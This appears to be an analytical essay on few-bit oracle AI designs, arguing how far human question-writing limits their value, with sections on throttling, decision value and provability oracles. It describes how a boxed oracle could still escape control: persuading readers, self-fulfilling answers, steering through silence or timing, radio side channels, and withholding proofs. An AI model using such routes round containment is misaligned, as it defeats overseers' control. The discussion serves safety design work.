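# Human question writing as the limit on what a few-bit AI oracle can do

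## Few-bit oracles and the argument that questions limit them

An oracle AI is an AI system that is allowed to affect the world only by answering people's questions. It controls no machines and sends no messages on its own initiative. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, and the idea comes up regularly as a way to make a superintelligent system safe. It appeals because builders who cannot be sure what a very capable system will do with its abilities can restrict it to giving advice.

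Some designers would also limit the oracle's advice to a few bits, such as a yes or no, or one item from a list that people wrote beforehand. Such a narrow output leaves little room for harm, but it may also limit how much the oracle can help, because people must think of the question and the possible answers before it contributes anything. People mostly want an oracle for problems they do not understand, and they seem least likely to ask good questions about those problems.

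### Early proposals

Bostrom's 2005 post *Re: Passive AI*, a reply to Michael Wilson on the SL4 mailing list, is an early defence of oracles. Wilson thought an oracle much easier to build than the more ambitious schemes for a friendly AI, but still very dangerous. Wilson wrote that anyone who asks it for a plan allows it to "optimise reality to the maximum degree permitted by using you as intermediary". Bostrom replied that the goal of answering a question under a few simple constraints looks easier to specify than the goal of remaking the world as humanity would wish. Bostrom imagined an oracle limited to five seconds of computing and a ten-page print-out. The right to ask would have to be limited, but "a wise asker" could put questions that made the next steps in AI development safer. If the askers did not know how to proceed, they could ask the oracle for advice about that too.

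*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) describes a more restrictive version than one that allows ten pages of output. The journal article examines methods of controlling an oracle AI, recommends narrow and specific questions, and proposes throttling the output. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. An undated companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, argues that oracles are worth trying anyway for a political reason. Groups with opposed values would each build a different "safe" autonomous AI, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately.

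### How an answer can do harm

A boxed AI that cannot act physically can still try to persuade the people who read its output. The companion paper treats persuasion as such a system's quickest way to power, and cites text-based games in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played the boxed AI. Each of his five opponents stood to gain $10 by refusing to let it out, but three let it out. This is weak evidence, but much better evidence now exists.

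Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders on British policy questions. On a 0-to-100 scale, the AI systems moved people's agreement 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's ran to 294 words and arrived almost at once. The researchers therefore limited an AI to replies of about 51 words at human speed, which cut its lead over debaters who had since received extra coaching from 4.1 points to zero.

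This is about as direct a test of throttling as anyone could run on present systems, and it supports the basic idea that an AI persuades less when its output is restricted. It also shows that limiting an AI to short, slow messages is not enough to prevent persuasion. The restricted AI did as well as the coached debaters, who shifted opinion by 9.7 points relative to a neutral chat.

An AI that can write free text cannot necessarily steer its users wherever it likes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot argued covertly against some users' opinions on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. Eight weeks of this moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Much of the difference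 arose because the subject rarely came up, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned.

An oracle does not lack such openings, because its users raise the subject themselves and want to act on the answer. In a side experiment closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues gave participants an incentive to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to portray social media favorably or to be balanced. The chatbot was far short of superintelligence, and its slanted version had a modest effect, moving attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

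In all these experiments somebody told the AI to persuade. The worry is that an oracle would influence people without being told to. An oracle rewarded when its prediction comes true can earn that reward by predicting well, or by giving an answer that makes itself true once people read it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will see the answer too. If the oracle announces 0.9, money and effort arrive and 0.9 turns out right. If it announces 0.1, they stay away and 0.1 turns out right. Either answer would be accurate, and the oracle's choice between them decides what happens to the company. Heitzig stresses that even a system with no aims of its own changes the world in this way, because people consult oracles so that the answers can influence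 what they do. The danger is in letting a capable system choose among several self-fulfilling answers.

### Counting the output in bits

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one of N items takes log2 N bits, the number of times one must halve the list to reach a single item. A list of eight candidate drugs shrinks to four, then two, then one, so naming one drug takes three bits. Since k bits can distinguish at most 2^k items, ten bits are enough for a list of 1,024.

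The strictest format in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* allows three answers (yes, no and undetermined), or about 1.6 bits. A probability to three figures, which the paper gives as a riskier format, allows roughly a thousand values, or about ten bits. The paper concedes that the comparison is less simple than this, because a fuller answer saves follow-up questions, and every extra answer is another chance to pass on part of a hidden message.

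Ordinary prose carries far more information than a few-bit answer. Even if grammar and sense left the writer only two choices at each word, a 51-word message from the persuasion experiment would carry 51 bits, making it one of more than two quadrillion possible messages. A person can read a list of eight drugs beforehand and cross off any they would be unwilling to let a malicious oracle pick, but nobody could check every possible message that way.

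This is the main benefit of the limit, but it doesn't make the oracle completely safe. The founder's oracle needs only one bit to choose between two futures for the company if "yes" and "no" are both self-fulfilling. According to the companion paper, throttled oracles in general could still push human development in a particular direction through their permitted answers. The count of possible outputs must also include everything the system can vary. If it may decline to answer, silence is another output it could use to steer events.

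### The low-bandwidth oracle

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke turned throttling into a specific design in 2017 and revised it in 2018. People give their low-bandwidth oracle a problem, and it answers by picking one item from L, a short list of permitted outputs that people fix in advance. A reward function R then assigns a number to what happens next. The oracle's only task is to pick the item a with the highest expected reward, E[R | a].

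All of this happens within one episode, meaning one question, one answer and one reward, after which the oracle has nothing further to gain. Armstrong's 2019 post *Contest* spells out the conditions: the reward arrives before the episode ends, nobody asks the oracle anything else in the meantime, and its motivation extends only to doing well on that one episode. Without them the cap on output would mean rather little. An oracle that stood to gain from later questions could shade today's answer so as to receive an easier question tomorrow, and many three-bit nudges might add up to a plan. (Armstrong and O'Rourke paired this design with another, the counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer.)

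Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that the list and the reward function together define the question. Much of the difficulty starts here. Suppose doctors give the oracle eight drugs and ask which is the best treatment for high blood pressure. If the reward is the fall in a patient's blood pressure after four weeks, the oracle will pick the drug that produces the largest fall, even if that drug ruins the kidneys within a year. If the reward is a score from a panel of cardiologists, it will pick the drug that cardiologists like. The English sentence is the same in both cases, but the oracle has correctly answered two different questions.

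So people have to supply three things before the oracle does anything:

- the question itself, including whatever background the oracle needs to make sense of it;
- the candidate answers, which are the items on the list;
- the measure of success, which determines the reward.

Together these make up question formulation, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. The doctors may have misdiagnosed the patient. The right drug may be missing from the list, in which case the oracle will pick the best of the wrong ones. Adding "none of these" as a ninth item only increases the output from 3 bits to about 3.2, but if the oracle picks it, the doctors learn only that something is missing, not what it is.

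Success is also hard to measure because the reward must arrive by the end of the episode, so people have to estimate any later effects by then. To judge a medical treatment, for example, they can wait ten years to find out whether it worked, or they can reward an early sign of success and hope that the sign is reliable.

A human expert who is asked a muddled question will usually say it is muddled and suggest a better one. Armstrong describes losing this help as a drawback of the safer designs, in which people can no longer ask whatever they like or hold long discussions to clarify their terms.

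*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current Scientist AI proposal, which eases some of this burden. It describes earlier work on oracles as trying to contain a superintelligence that already existed. The proposal is instead to train a system, the Predictor, so that it is unlikely to develop preferences about outcomes at all. The Predictor receives a true-or-false statement and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. The standard for every answer is the probability that ideal reasoning from the data would give, so nobody has to invent a reward for each query. The statement still has to come from outside the Predictor, either from a person or from the program around it. A learned component called the Explainer proposes further statements, but its job is to help evaluate a query that somebody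 has already asked. If nobody thinks to ask about a hypothesis, even a good estimate of its probability goes unused.

### The bottleneck argument

Put as a series of premises, the argument that question formulation limits a low-bandwidth oracle runs as follows.

1. A k-bit answer only selects among at most 2^k options, and the question fixes those options.
2. So the content of a useful answer must already be in the question.
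3. For safety, people must write the question without the oracle's help.
4. People write poor questions about problems they do not understand.

Conclusion: human question formulation caps the usefulness of a low-bandwidth oracle.

The 2^k limit on a single answer follows from arithmetic. Asking repeatedly raises the limit, because n answers of k bits each can distinguish up to 2^(nk) possibilities. People can in principle do this by splitting a complex question into many yes/no questions.

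The step from there to "the content must already be in the question" is more doubtful, because "in the question" could mean two things. It could mean that somebody has thought of the winning answer and written it down, as with the eight drugs, or only that the question describes a set containing the answer. A chemist can put "every molecule with at most twelve atoms from this table" on the list without having thought of most of those molecules, and the oracle needs only about 30 bits to pick one item from a billion. The chemist would then not have to think of the answer first, but would still have to know that it lies somewhere in that family and how to score it. The safety case for a short list also rested largely on people being able to inspect the items for danger before the oracle picks one, which nobody can do for a billion items.

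Whether people write poor questions about problems they do not understand is an empirical matter that information theory cannot settle. A vague or incomplete question may waste only some of the oracle's ability. Poor questions would severely limit the oracle only if even a perfect choice among the options they offer did little to solve the problem.

The remaining requirement is that people write the question without the oracle's help. Bostrom suggested in 2005 that people could ask an oracle for better questions, and an oracle with ten pages of output can provide them without any extra bandwidth. For a low-bandwidth oracle, this may defeat the purpose of limiting its output. Suppose the oracle drafts the eight candidate answers itself, at twenty words each. Its final choice is still three bits, but people have now read 160 words of free-text output, which the oracle composed itself rather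 than picked from their list. That is about three times the length of the messages that shifted opinions in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. People are therefore limited to the questions they can think of unless they accept the oracle's help, which may reopen the channel they had closed.

An oracle can give more or less help with the questions. For example, if people draft four questions and let the oracle pick which one to answer, its choice adds two bits to its output.

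## What choosing from a human-written list is worth

The first two premises of the bottleneck argument limit how much information a few-bit answer can contain, but not how much the answer is worth. A short answer can be worth a great deal, such as the four-digit code to a locked safe, which is only about 13 bits.

### The value of an answer

Decision theorists value an answer by its effect on a decision. They take the expected result of the best decision people could make with the answer, and subtract the expected result of the best decision they could make without it:

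value = E_a[ max_d E(u | d, a) ] − max_d E(u | d)

Here a is the answer, d is a decision and u is the worth of what follows.

Suppose doctors have two drugs for a patient. Exactly one of them works, and it lowers blood pressure by 10 points. The doctors think there is a 60% chance that it is drug A. Without help, they prescribe A and expect a fall of 6 points. If an oracle tells them which drug works, they can expect the full 10, so this one-bit answer is worth 4 points.

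Now suppose the doctors ask about a marker in the patient's blood instead. A yes would raise their confidence in drug A to 0.65, a no would lower it to 0.55, and the two answers are equally likely. They would know more about the patient, but they would prescribe A either way, so the expected fall would stay at 6 points. The answer is worth nothing to them, as is any answer that cannot change the decision. If one decision is best whatever the answer, its expected result, averaged over the possible answers, is the same as it was before they asked.

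The amount of information in the answer is a separate quantity. If the asker expects a yes with probability p, a truthful answer carries on average

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

bits. Information theorists call this the entropy of the question. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5, and falls to 0.47 bits at p = 0.1 and 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. People who ask questions whose answers they can mostly foresee therefore waste much of a narrow channel. But a question with high entropy can be useless too. Whether the patient's birthday falls on an even-numbered day carries almost a full bit and helps nobody. And if there is a 1% chance that drug A would kill this patient, asking about it yields only 0.08 bits on average, yet it may be the best question the doctors could ask.

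### The best of N human ideas

Valuing a whole list requires some model of what people write on it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a convenient example, in which people list research projects in fields such as machine learning, biotechnology and economics, and ask the oracle which is most likely to succeed. Funding only the chosen project would leave nothing to compare it with, so the paper proposes also funding another project picked at random from the list, and rewarding the oracle for how much better its own choice turns out. This gain over a random pick is a natural first measure of what the choice is worth.

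Assume the N projects are independent draws from the supply of human ideas, their quality follows a normal distribution, and the oracle always picks the best one. The chance that a single idea is more than x standard deviations above the average shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2). The best of N ideas should be about where that chance equals 1/N, which gives x = sqrt(2 ln N). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that the expected best never exceeds this value and approaches it as N grows.

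The formula greatly overestimates the expected best of a short list, so exact values are better there. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates them for lists of up to 200. For longer lists, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives an integral for the average gap between the highest and lowest of N draws, and the expected best is half that gap.

| Items on the list | Bits | Expected gain over a random pick (standard deviations) | sqrt(2 ln N) |
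|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.77 | 2.35 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3.25 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | about 20 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The returns diminish quickly. Going from ten bits to twenty requires about a thousand times as many ideas and adds only 1.6 standard deviations. If people could instead make every project on the ten-bit list one standard deviation better, the expected best would also rise by one standard deviation. Getting the same improvement from a longer list would take roughly 55,000 projects, or almost six extra bits, and the next standard deviation would take about seven more. *Whether or Where?* (2026) gives a general rule for normal tails. Raising the top score by one unit means multiplying the number of projects by roughly e^(a/σ²), where σ is the spread and a is approximately the current top score, so the multiplier grows as the top score rises.

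A strict output limit therefore still allows much of the gain from choosing. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust no message longer than five bits. A five-bit list has 32 items and an expected gain of 2.07 standard deviations, which is 64% of the gain from a ten-bit list. Under these assumptions, designers who want a more useful oracle should usually work on the candidates before they argue for more bandwidth.

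A wider spread in quality makes a list more valuable even if the average stays the same. Doubling the spread doubles the gain from choosing the best idea, whatever the list's length. The best of sixteen bold ideas with twice the usual spread is expected to be 3.5 ordinary standard deviations above the average, which beats the best of 1,024 ordinary ideas with the same average. Similarity between ideas reduces the gain. If half the variance in quality is common to the whole list, perhaps because everybody read the same textbooks, the gain is multiplied by sqrt(0.5), or about 0.71, and a list of 1,024 such ideas is worth about as much as 57 independent ones. People can't escape the limit by arranging the list cleverly. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) includes a short proof that the expected best of N normal candidates is at most σ sqrt(2 ln N),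 however their qualities depend on one another.

This holds even if quality is not exactly normal. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, studied systems that draft n replies and keep the one with the highest score. If the tails of the score distribution are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with spread σ, the expected gain is at most σ sqrt(2(ln n − (n − 1)/n)), which is 3.44σ for 1,024 drafts. Mroueh concludes that a better method of optimising the score cannot improve how the gain grows; only heavier tails can. This is good support for the bottleneck argument, because the oracle in the model already picks the best item every time, so making it more intelligent adds nothing.

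### What people could have picked without the oracle

A random pick is a low standard, however, because people would not normally choose a project by lottery. The value of an answer depends on how much it improves on the best decision they could have made by themselves. If their own ratings of the projects correlate with true quality at r, they already get a fraction r of the gain over a random pick, and the oracle adds the rest. With r = 0.3 and a list of sixteen, people gain 0.53 standard deviations by themselves and the oracle adds 1.24.

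In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) suggest that r is often low. They tested groups that invented product ideas and then chose among them. In their account, the quality of the idea a group selects depends on how many ideas it has, how good they are on average, how much they vary, and how well the group can tell the good ones from the bad. Groups were weak at telling them apart, whether members worked together throughout or alone first. An oracle that picks from a list takes over this weak step, and people still do everything else.

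The content of the answer was already in the question, but this matters less than the second premise implies. Writing down the best idea does people little good if they can't recognise it on the list. A research funder with a thousand proposals and poor judgement could gain a lot from the ten bits needed to pick one.

The correlation can also reduce the oracle's value, because people supply the measure of success. If the reward has a correlation of 0.5 with what they want, an oracle that maximises the reward gets them only half the gain, or about 1.6 standard deviations on the ten-bit list. They would do slightly better with a perfect measure and a list of sixteen.

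### When a few ideas are worth far more than the rest

The normal distribution has thin tails, so extreme values are very rare and not much larger than the values just below them. The quality of ideas might instead have heavy tails, with a few ideas worth many times more than the typical one. A standard model of heavy tails is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an idea is worth more than x falls as x^(−β). A smaller β means a heavier tail.

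Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, works out how the tail of the distribution affects the best of many draws, in a theory where the economy uses only the best idea found so far. After K draws from an exponential distribution, which has a fairly thin tail, the best grows like ln K. With a Pareto distribution it grows like K^(1/β). If β = 2, the expected value of the best idea is 3.6 times the average on a list of sixteen, 28 times on a list of 1,024, and 886 times on a list of a million. Six extra bits now multiply the expected best by eight. Doubling the value of every idea on the list is worth only two extra bits, so people with mediocre ideas can make up for it by writing more of them, which loosens the bottleneck considerably.

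*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of distributions that includes intermediate cases. In this family, the expected best of N draws grows like (ln N)^(1/θ). The tail is normal when θ = 2, exponential when θ = 1, and heavy when θ is below 1. Lengthening a list from ten bits to sixteen raises (ln N)^(1/θ) by 26% when θ = 2, by 60% when θ = 1, and by 156% when θ = 0.5.

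It would be very useful to know which of these cases research ideas resemble, but the evidence is mixed. Most of it concerns payoffs measured long after someone chose the idea.

The best data on heavy tails come from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, analysed about 1,505 experiments there, each of which showed a proposed change to some users and compared them with others. They estimated a tail so heavy that the variance of idea quality is infinite, which corresponds to a β between 1 and 2. They concluded that Bing should test more ideas on fewer users each, and that it could run 20% more experiments just by no longer screening out ideas beforehand. This is a reason not to prune an oracle's list by judgement alone, although engineers' changes to a mature product are very different from ideas about a problem nobody understands.

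Results differ by the kind of invention. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) fits a power law with an exponent of about 2/3 to the estimated value of new drugs, using figures for each tenth of the ranking. An exponent that low makes the average infinite, so the expected gain from a longer list has no finite value. But the paper also cites a sample of about 800 high-value patents for which a lognormal distribution fits best and a power law is firmly rejected.

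A lognormal quantity is one whose logarithm is normally distributed. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the best of 1,024 ideas is typically about 26 times as good as the median idea, and the best of a million is about 130 times as good. A long list therefore helps much more than it would if quality were normally distributed, though much less than it would if quality had a Pareto tail with β = 2.

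Jones thinks evidence from the wider economy favours thin tails. If ideas came from a Pareto tail, a constant yearly number of valuable new ideas could sustain steady growth, since each would be a large improvement. With thin tails, the improvements are small, so steady growth needs more of them every year. The yearly flows of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have risen substantially. This evidence is rather indirect, because people may patent and publish more for reasons unrelated to the quality of their ideas.

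*Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences* (2023) shows that the very heavy tails of citation counts can arise by pure chance, and concludes that citations cannot indicate scientific quality.

The payoffs of research are probably more unequal than a normal distribution allows, and a lognormal is a reasonable guess. How much this helps a low-bandwidth oracle depends on where the inequality comes from. A long list is valuable if ideas differ greatly in quality. But if the measure of success occasionally has enormous errors, the winner from a long enough list will usually be an idea whose score was inflated by error, and its expected quality falls back towards the average. Zhang and colleagues study a version of this problem in language models, where training on a heavy-tailed score can raise the score without improving what it was meant to measure.

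The bottleneck argument is most convincing if human ideas have no long upper tail, which may be true of some problems. Suppose everyone lacks the same key concept, so the value of people's ideas is spread evenly between zero and a ceiling. The best of N ideas is then expected to reach N/(N + 1) of the ceiling. With 16 ideas that is 94%, and the other 1,008 ideas on a ten-bit list add less than six percentage points.

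Heavy tails do not make a better idea any easier to find, either. Jones proves that after K draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. The tail affects only the size of the improvement. *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes measuring selection by the chance that a random draw would be at least as good as the result, expressed in bits. By this measure, a ten-bit oracle can deliver an idea that about one human idea in a thousand would match. A problem that needs an idea only one human attempt in a trillion would match requires about forty bits of selection, so people must make up the other thirty by writing better candidates.

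### Choosing a question before guessing

So far the oracle has picked the winner directly. Often the permitted output is too small for that, and the answer can only narrow down a search that people then finish themselves. Suppose an engineer has four hypotheses about why a machine fails, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and can test them one at a time. The best plan is to test them from the most likely down. On average this takes

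1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.0 guesses.

Before starting, the engineer may ask the oracle one yes/no question. An obvious question is whether the true hypothesis is in the more likely half of the list. Whatever the answer, two hypotheses remain, and the engineer tests the likelier one first. This takes one guess if the first or third hypothesis is true and two if the second or fourth is, for an average of 1.4 guesses.

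A better question is whether the true hypothesis has an odd rank, that is, whether it is the most likely or third most likely. This separates the top two hypotheses, so the engineer finds the true one on the first guess if it is either of them. The average number of guesses falls to 1.3. Burin and Shayevitz (2017), in *Reducing Guesswork via an Unreliable Oracle*, proved that no question can do better when the oracle is truthful. The best questions are exactly those that separate ranks 1 and 2, ranks 3 and 4, and so on. With such a question, the expected number of guesses is half the original number plus half the total probability of the odd ranks, here ½(2.0 + 0.6) = 1.3.

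The engineer could not have used entropy to choose the odd-rank question over asking whether the most likely hypothesis is true. Both questions split the probability 0.4 to 0.6 and carry 0.97 bits, but the odd-rank question leaves 1.3 expected guesses and the other leaves 1.4.

The difference is only a tenth of a guess because the example is small. With twenty hypotheses, each half as likely as the one before, the search takes about 2 guesses without help. Asking whether the truth is in the top ten saves about a hundredth of a guess, since the answer is almost certainly yes. Asking whether the truth's rank is odd saves two thirds of a guess.

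The rule extends to longer answers. With k bits, people deal the hypotheses in order of rank into 2^k groups, one to each group in turn, and ask which group contains the true one. Burin and Shayevitz show that each additional bit roughly halves the expected number of guesses. For 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, a three-bit answer cuts that number from 512.5 to 64.5.

Ardimanov, Shayevitz and Tamo (2018), in *Minimum Guesswork with an Unreliable Oracle*, proved that the odd/even question remains the best yes/no question when the oracle lies at random, whatever the fixed rate of lying. With more than two permitted answers, dealing out the hypotheses by rank can stop being optimal if the oracle gives some wrong answers more often than others. An oracle with its own aims would presumably lie in that way.

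The asker must already have ranked the hypotheses to write any of these questions, which gives some support to the premise that poor understanding leads to poor questions. If the engineer swaps the second and third hypotheses, the odd/even question becomes the top-half question, and the average rises back to 1.4.

But the oracle's answer helps even an engineer whose ranking is exactly backwards, as long as the true hypothesis is on the list. This engineer needs 3.0 guesses on average without the oracle and 1.7 with the odd/even question. Asking saves 1.3 guesses, compared with only 0.7 for the well-informed engineer, who still finishes sooner.

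## The provability oracle: safe, but with what theorem to ask about?

The engineer with four hypotheses gains from a one-bit answer even after ranking them badly, because the true one is on the list, but in some research nobody has such a list. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a page on a website about AI alignment, states the bottleneck argument most sharply for this kind of research. It describes an oracle so restricted that it might be safe, and discusses what anyone could usefully ask it.

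Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is a short list of axioms about sets from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. A provability oracle tries to prove a theorem that people chose, starting from axioms like these. A checker examines the proof, and people see only the checker's one-bit verdict.

### How Alice gets down to one bit

Most of the Arbital page is an unfinished dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who doubts it is worth the trouble.

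Bob's first worry is that the AI will stick to answering questions only if its builders give it a stable goal of doing nothing else, which is hard to define formally. He also thinks the restriction sacrifices too much usefulness. A "genie", meaning an AI that acts in the world, could perhaps protect humanity from other superintelligent AIs, and it is much harder to see how an oracle would. An oracle would therefore not be worth building if it were 99.9% as difficult to build as a genie. People could ask the oracle to write the code for a genie, but an oracle that did so would be no easier to build safely than the genie.

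Alice answers by adding restrictions, and Bob objects to each of them.

| Alice's restriction | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| A sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots and a single radio link for answers | The AI may think of something people haven't, such as sending radio waves with the currents in its own transistors |
| Three layers of simulation, and no information about the hardware | It can manipulate the people who read its answers |
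| No information about people | It may deduce a great deal from its own code |
| Answers of only a few bits | The time it takes to answer carries information too |
| Control over the timing | What could anyone do with a few bits? |

Alice suggests using the few bits to ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of its difficulties with AI. Bob replies that people couldn't trust the answer. If the builders got the AI's goals wrong, it might cooperate with AIs that don't exist yet by naming whichever policy leads to a hostile AI.

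Alice then proposes asking the oracle to prove theorems that people have chosen in advance instead. The oracle sends its proofs to a verifier, which outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it. Bob, who has rejected every earlier proposal, agrees that this system "might actually work".

The output is no smaller than it was for the question about policies, but the oracle can no longer lie in one direction. It could name the worse policy as easily as the better one, but it cannot get a 1 for a false theorem, provided that the axioms are sound and the verifier has no flaw to exploit. As a comment on the page points out, it can still cause trouble by withholding a proof. Suppose people submit true safety theorems for two reactor designs, and the oracle proves only one. People will probably build that reactor, so the oracle has made the choice for them without stating anything false.

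Bob complains that the finished system is "now useless". Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. Alice says the box could advance mathematics in general, and Bob replies that this is just one more contribution among many. Alice calls that unfair, because the box could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years.

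Bob then gives a more specific reason, which is that "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them". His colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the mathematics of AI alignment, very rarely know exactly which theorem they want to prove. When they do, they find out within about a week whether it holds, and move on. Bob says that having the box from the start would have put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but theirs only "maybe a week or a month".

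A little arithmetic shows how strong this is if it is true. If a field spends a share f of its time on proofs, a perfect and instant prover speeds up the field by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − f)

as long as the rest of the work takes as long as before. A field that spends 90% of its time on proofs goes ten times faster. One that spends 1% of its time on them goes about 1% faster, and no amount of extra intelligence in the box improves on that.

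The weak point is the assumption that the rest of the work takes as long as before. Researchers often find a good theorem by trying bad ones. If testing a guess takes a week, they test only the guesses they already believe in, but if it takes a minute, they can test a hundred variants of a definition and keep the ones with the consequences they hoped for. Bob's estimate, which is one character's impression of one small institute, leaves this out because it counts only the theorems his colleagues wanted when proofs were hard to get. Still, testing variants of a definition doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know what to define, which may be the usual situation in a young field.

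(Alice finally proposes that the oracle suggest theorems itself, which Bob rejects because it would give the oracle a rich output channel again.)

### Useless for what?

By "useless", Bob means that the machine would not prevent a catastrophe, which is an unusual standard given that he concedes it would put parts of mathematics decades ahead. *Relevant limited AI*, by Yudkowsky and alexei, poses the open problem of describing an AI that is limited enough to be much safer but can still do something important enough to prevent disaster. Its main example is nearly the same box. The oracle outputs proofs of theorems that people supply, and a simple verifier, whose code the oracle has never seen, checks the proofs and then discards them.

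They accept that people might be able to contain this oracle, because it may have no options that people haven't thought of. But they write that nobody has yet stated a plan for using a superhuman ability to tell which theorems are provable to save the world. Announcing that humanity should build only provability oracles would not help, because humanity cannot coordinate on a single kind of AI forever, and the oracle has no obvious use that would stop other people from building more dangerous kinds.

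A plan may exist even though nobody has stated one, but there is reason to expect that finding it will be hard. The theorem people would most like to submit is "this AI design is safe", which requires a formal definition of "safe" that covers everything they care about. Anyone who could write that definition would already have done much of the work. Perhaps some simpler theorem would be decisive, but somebody would still have to think of it, which is Bob's complaint again.

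Yudkowsky would apparently be glad to hear of a useful theorem to ask about. In a debate about alignment quoted in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, he told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that if an AI that only proved theorems could perform a "pivotal act", one that saves the world, this line of research would "immediately trump everything else". "I would pivot there!", he said, because a system that is superhuman at formal proofs but pursues no goals of its own looks much easier to build.

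Yudkowsky's example was the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of two whole numbers and their sum. Suppose aliens promised humanity a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof. People could then try to build a shallow system that had memorised enormous numbers of proof patterns, and that might be enough. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, has since announced a proof, which he and a colleague found by working "heavily heavily" with the company's AI model Claude. The announcement also covers many other well-known number theory problems. Without the aliens' offer, a proof does nothing about dangerous AI, which is why Yudkowsky had to include them in the example.

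*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* also attempts an answer. Its plan is to use a mathematical AI to earn, say, $100 billion in fields such as finance, nuclear energy, theoretical chemistry and materials science. The money would pay for an international organisation that watches for dangerous AI research, persuades people to stop it, and builds support for an international ban. The post calls an earlier version "a stupid plan", in the hope that readers will improve it.

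A commenter replied that the post contains two plans, one for getting rich and another for spending the money on saving the world, and the post's author agreed. That seems right, and it means the reply doesn't answer Bob's point. The theorems matter only for getting rich. The plan for saving the world would work equally well with money from a rich donor, which the author thinks may be the most likely option, and it would still face all the difficulties of persuading governments and laboratories.

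The proposed AI is also less restricted than Alice's, because it hands over its proofs and answers questions about computer science. Few people know what to ask, though: the post explains that hardly anyone looks for profitable theorems because finding them takes a deep understanding of both mathematics and the field of application.

As a general claim about value, however, "useless" is wrong. Bob himself expects decades of progress in some fields. In some jobs, the verdict is also nearly all that people want. Engineers who design a braking system for trains can write down what it must never do, and a theorem stating that their software never does it is valuable to them even if nobody reads the proof. According to another comment on the Arbital page, the box is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that determines whether any combination of yes/no choices satisfies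 a given set of conditions. Many industrial problems have that form, such as whether a factory can meet all its orders with the machines it has.

People in these jobs can already say exactly what would count as success, which Bob's colleagues could not do. So although the bottleneck argument is a good reason not to rely on a provability oracle to prevent a catastrophe, it does little to show that we shouldn't want one.

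### Alice's example comes true

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the important points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. If it is true, mathematicians can say very precisely how many primes there are up to a given size. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

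The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checkers had accepted it. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The checks ran on an inert copy that malicious code in the original could not have affected. So Alice's verifier more or less exists. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) includes a table of results with a column of entries such as "pass" and "accepts", which is much like what users of Alice's box would see.

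Yudkowsky had hoped the prover would be a shallow specialist, but Claude is a general-purpose system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's reaction that the methods should generalise to anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. If Yudkowsky is right, the safety of a provability oracle built from such a system would depend on the box and the checker, because people could not count on the AI inside being narrow.

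Alpöge worked closely with Claude, and anyone can download the proof, so mathematicians received far more than Alice's single bit. This lets us compare the verdict with the rest of what they received.

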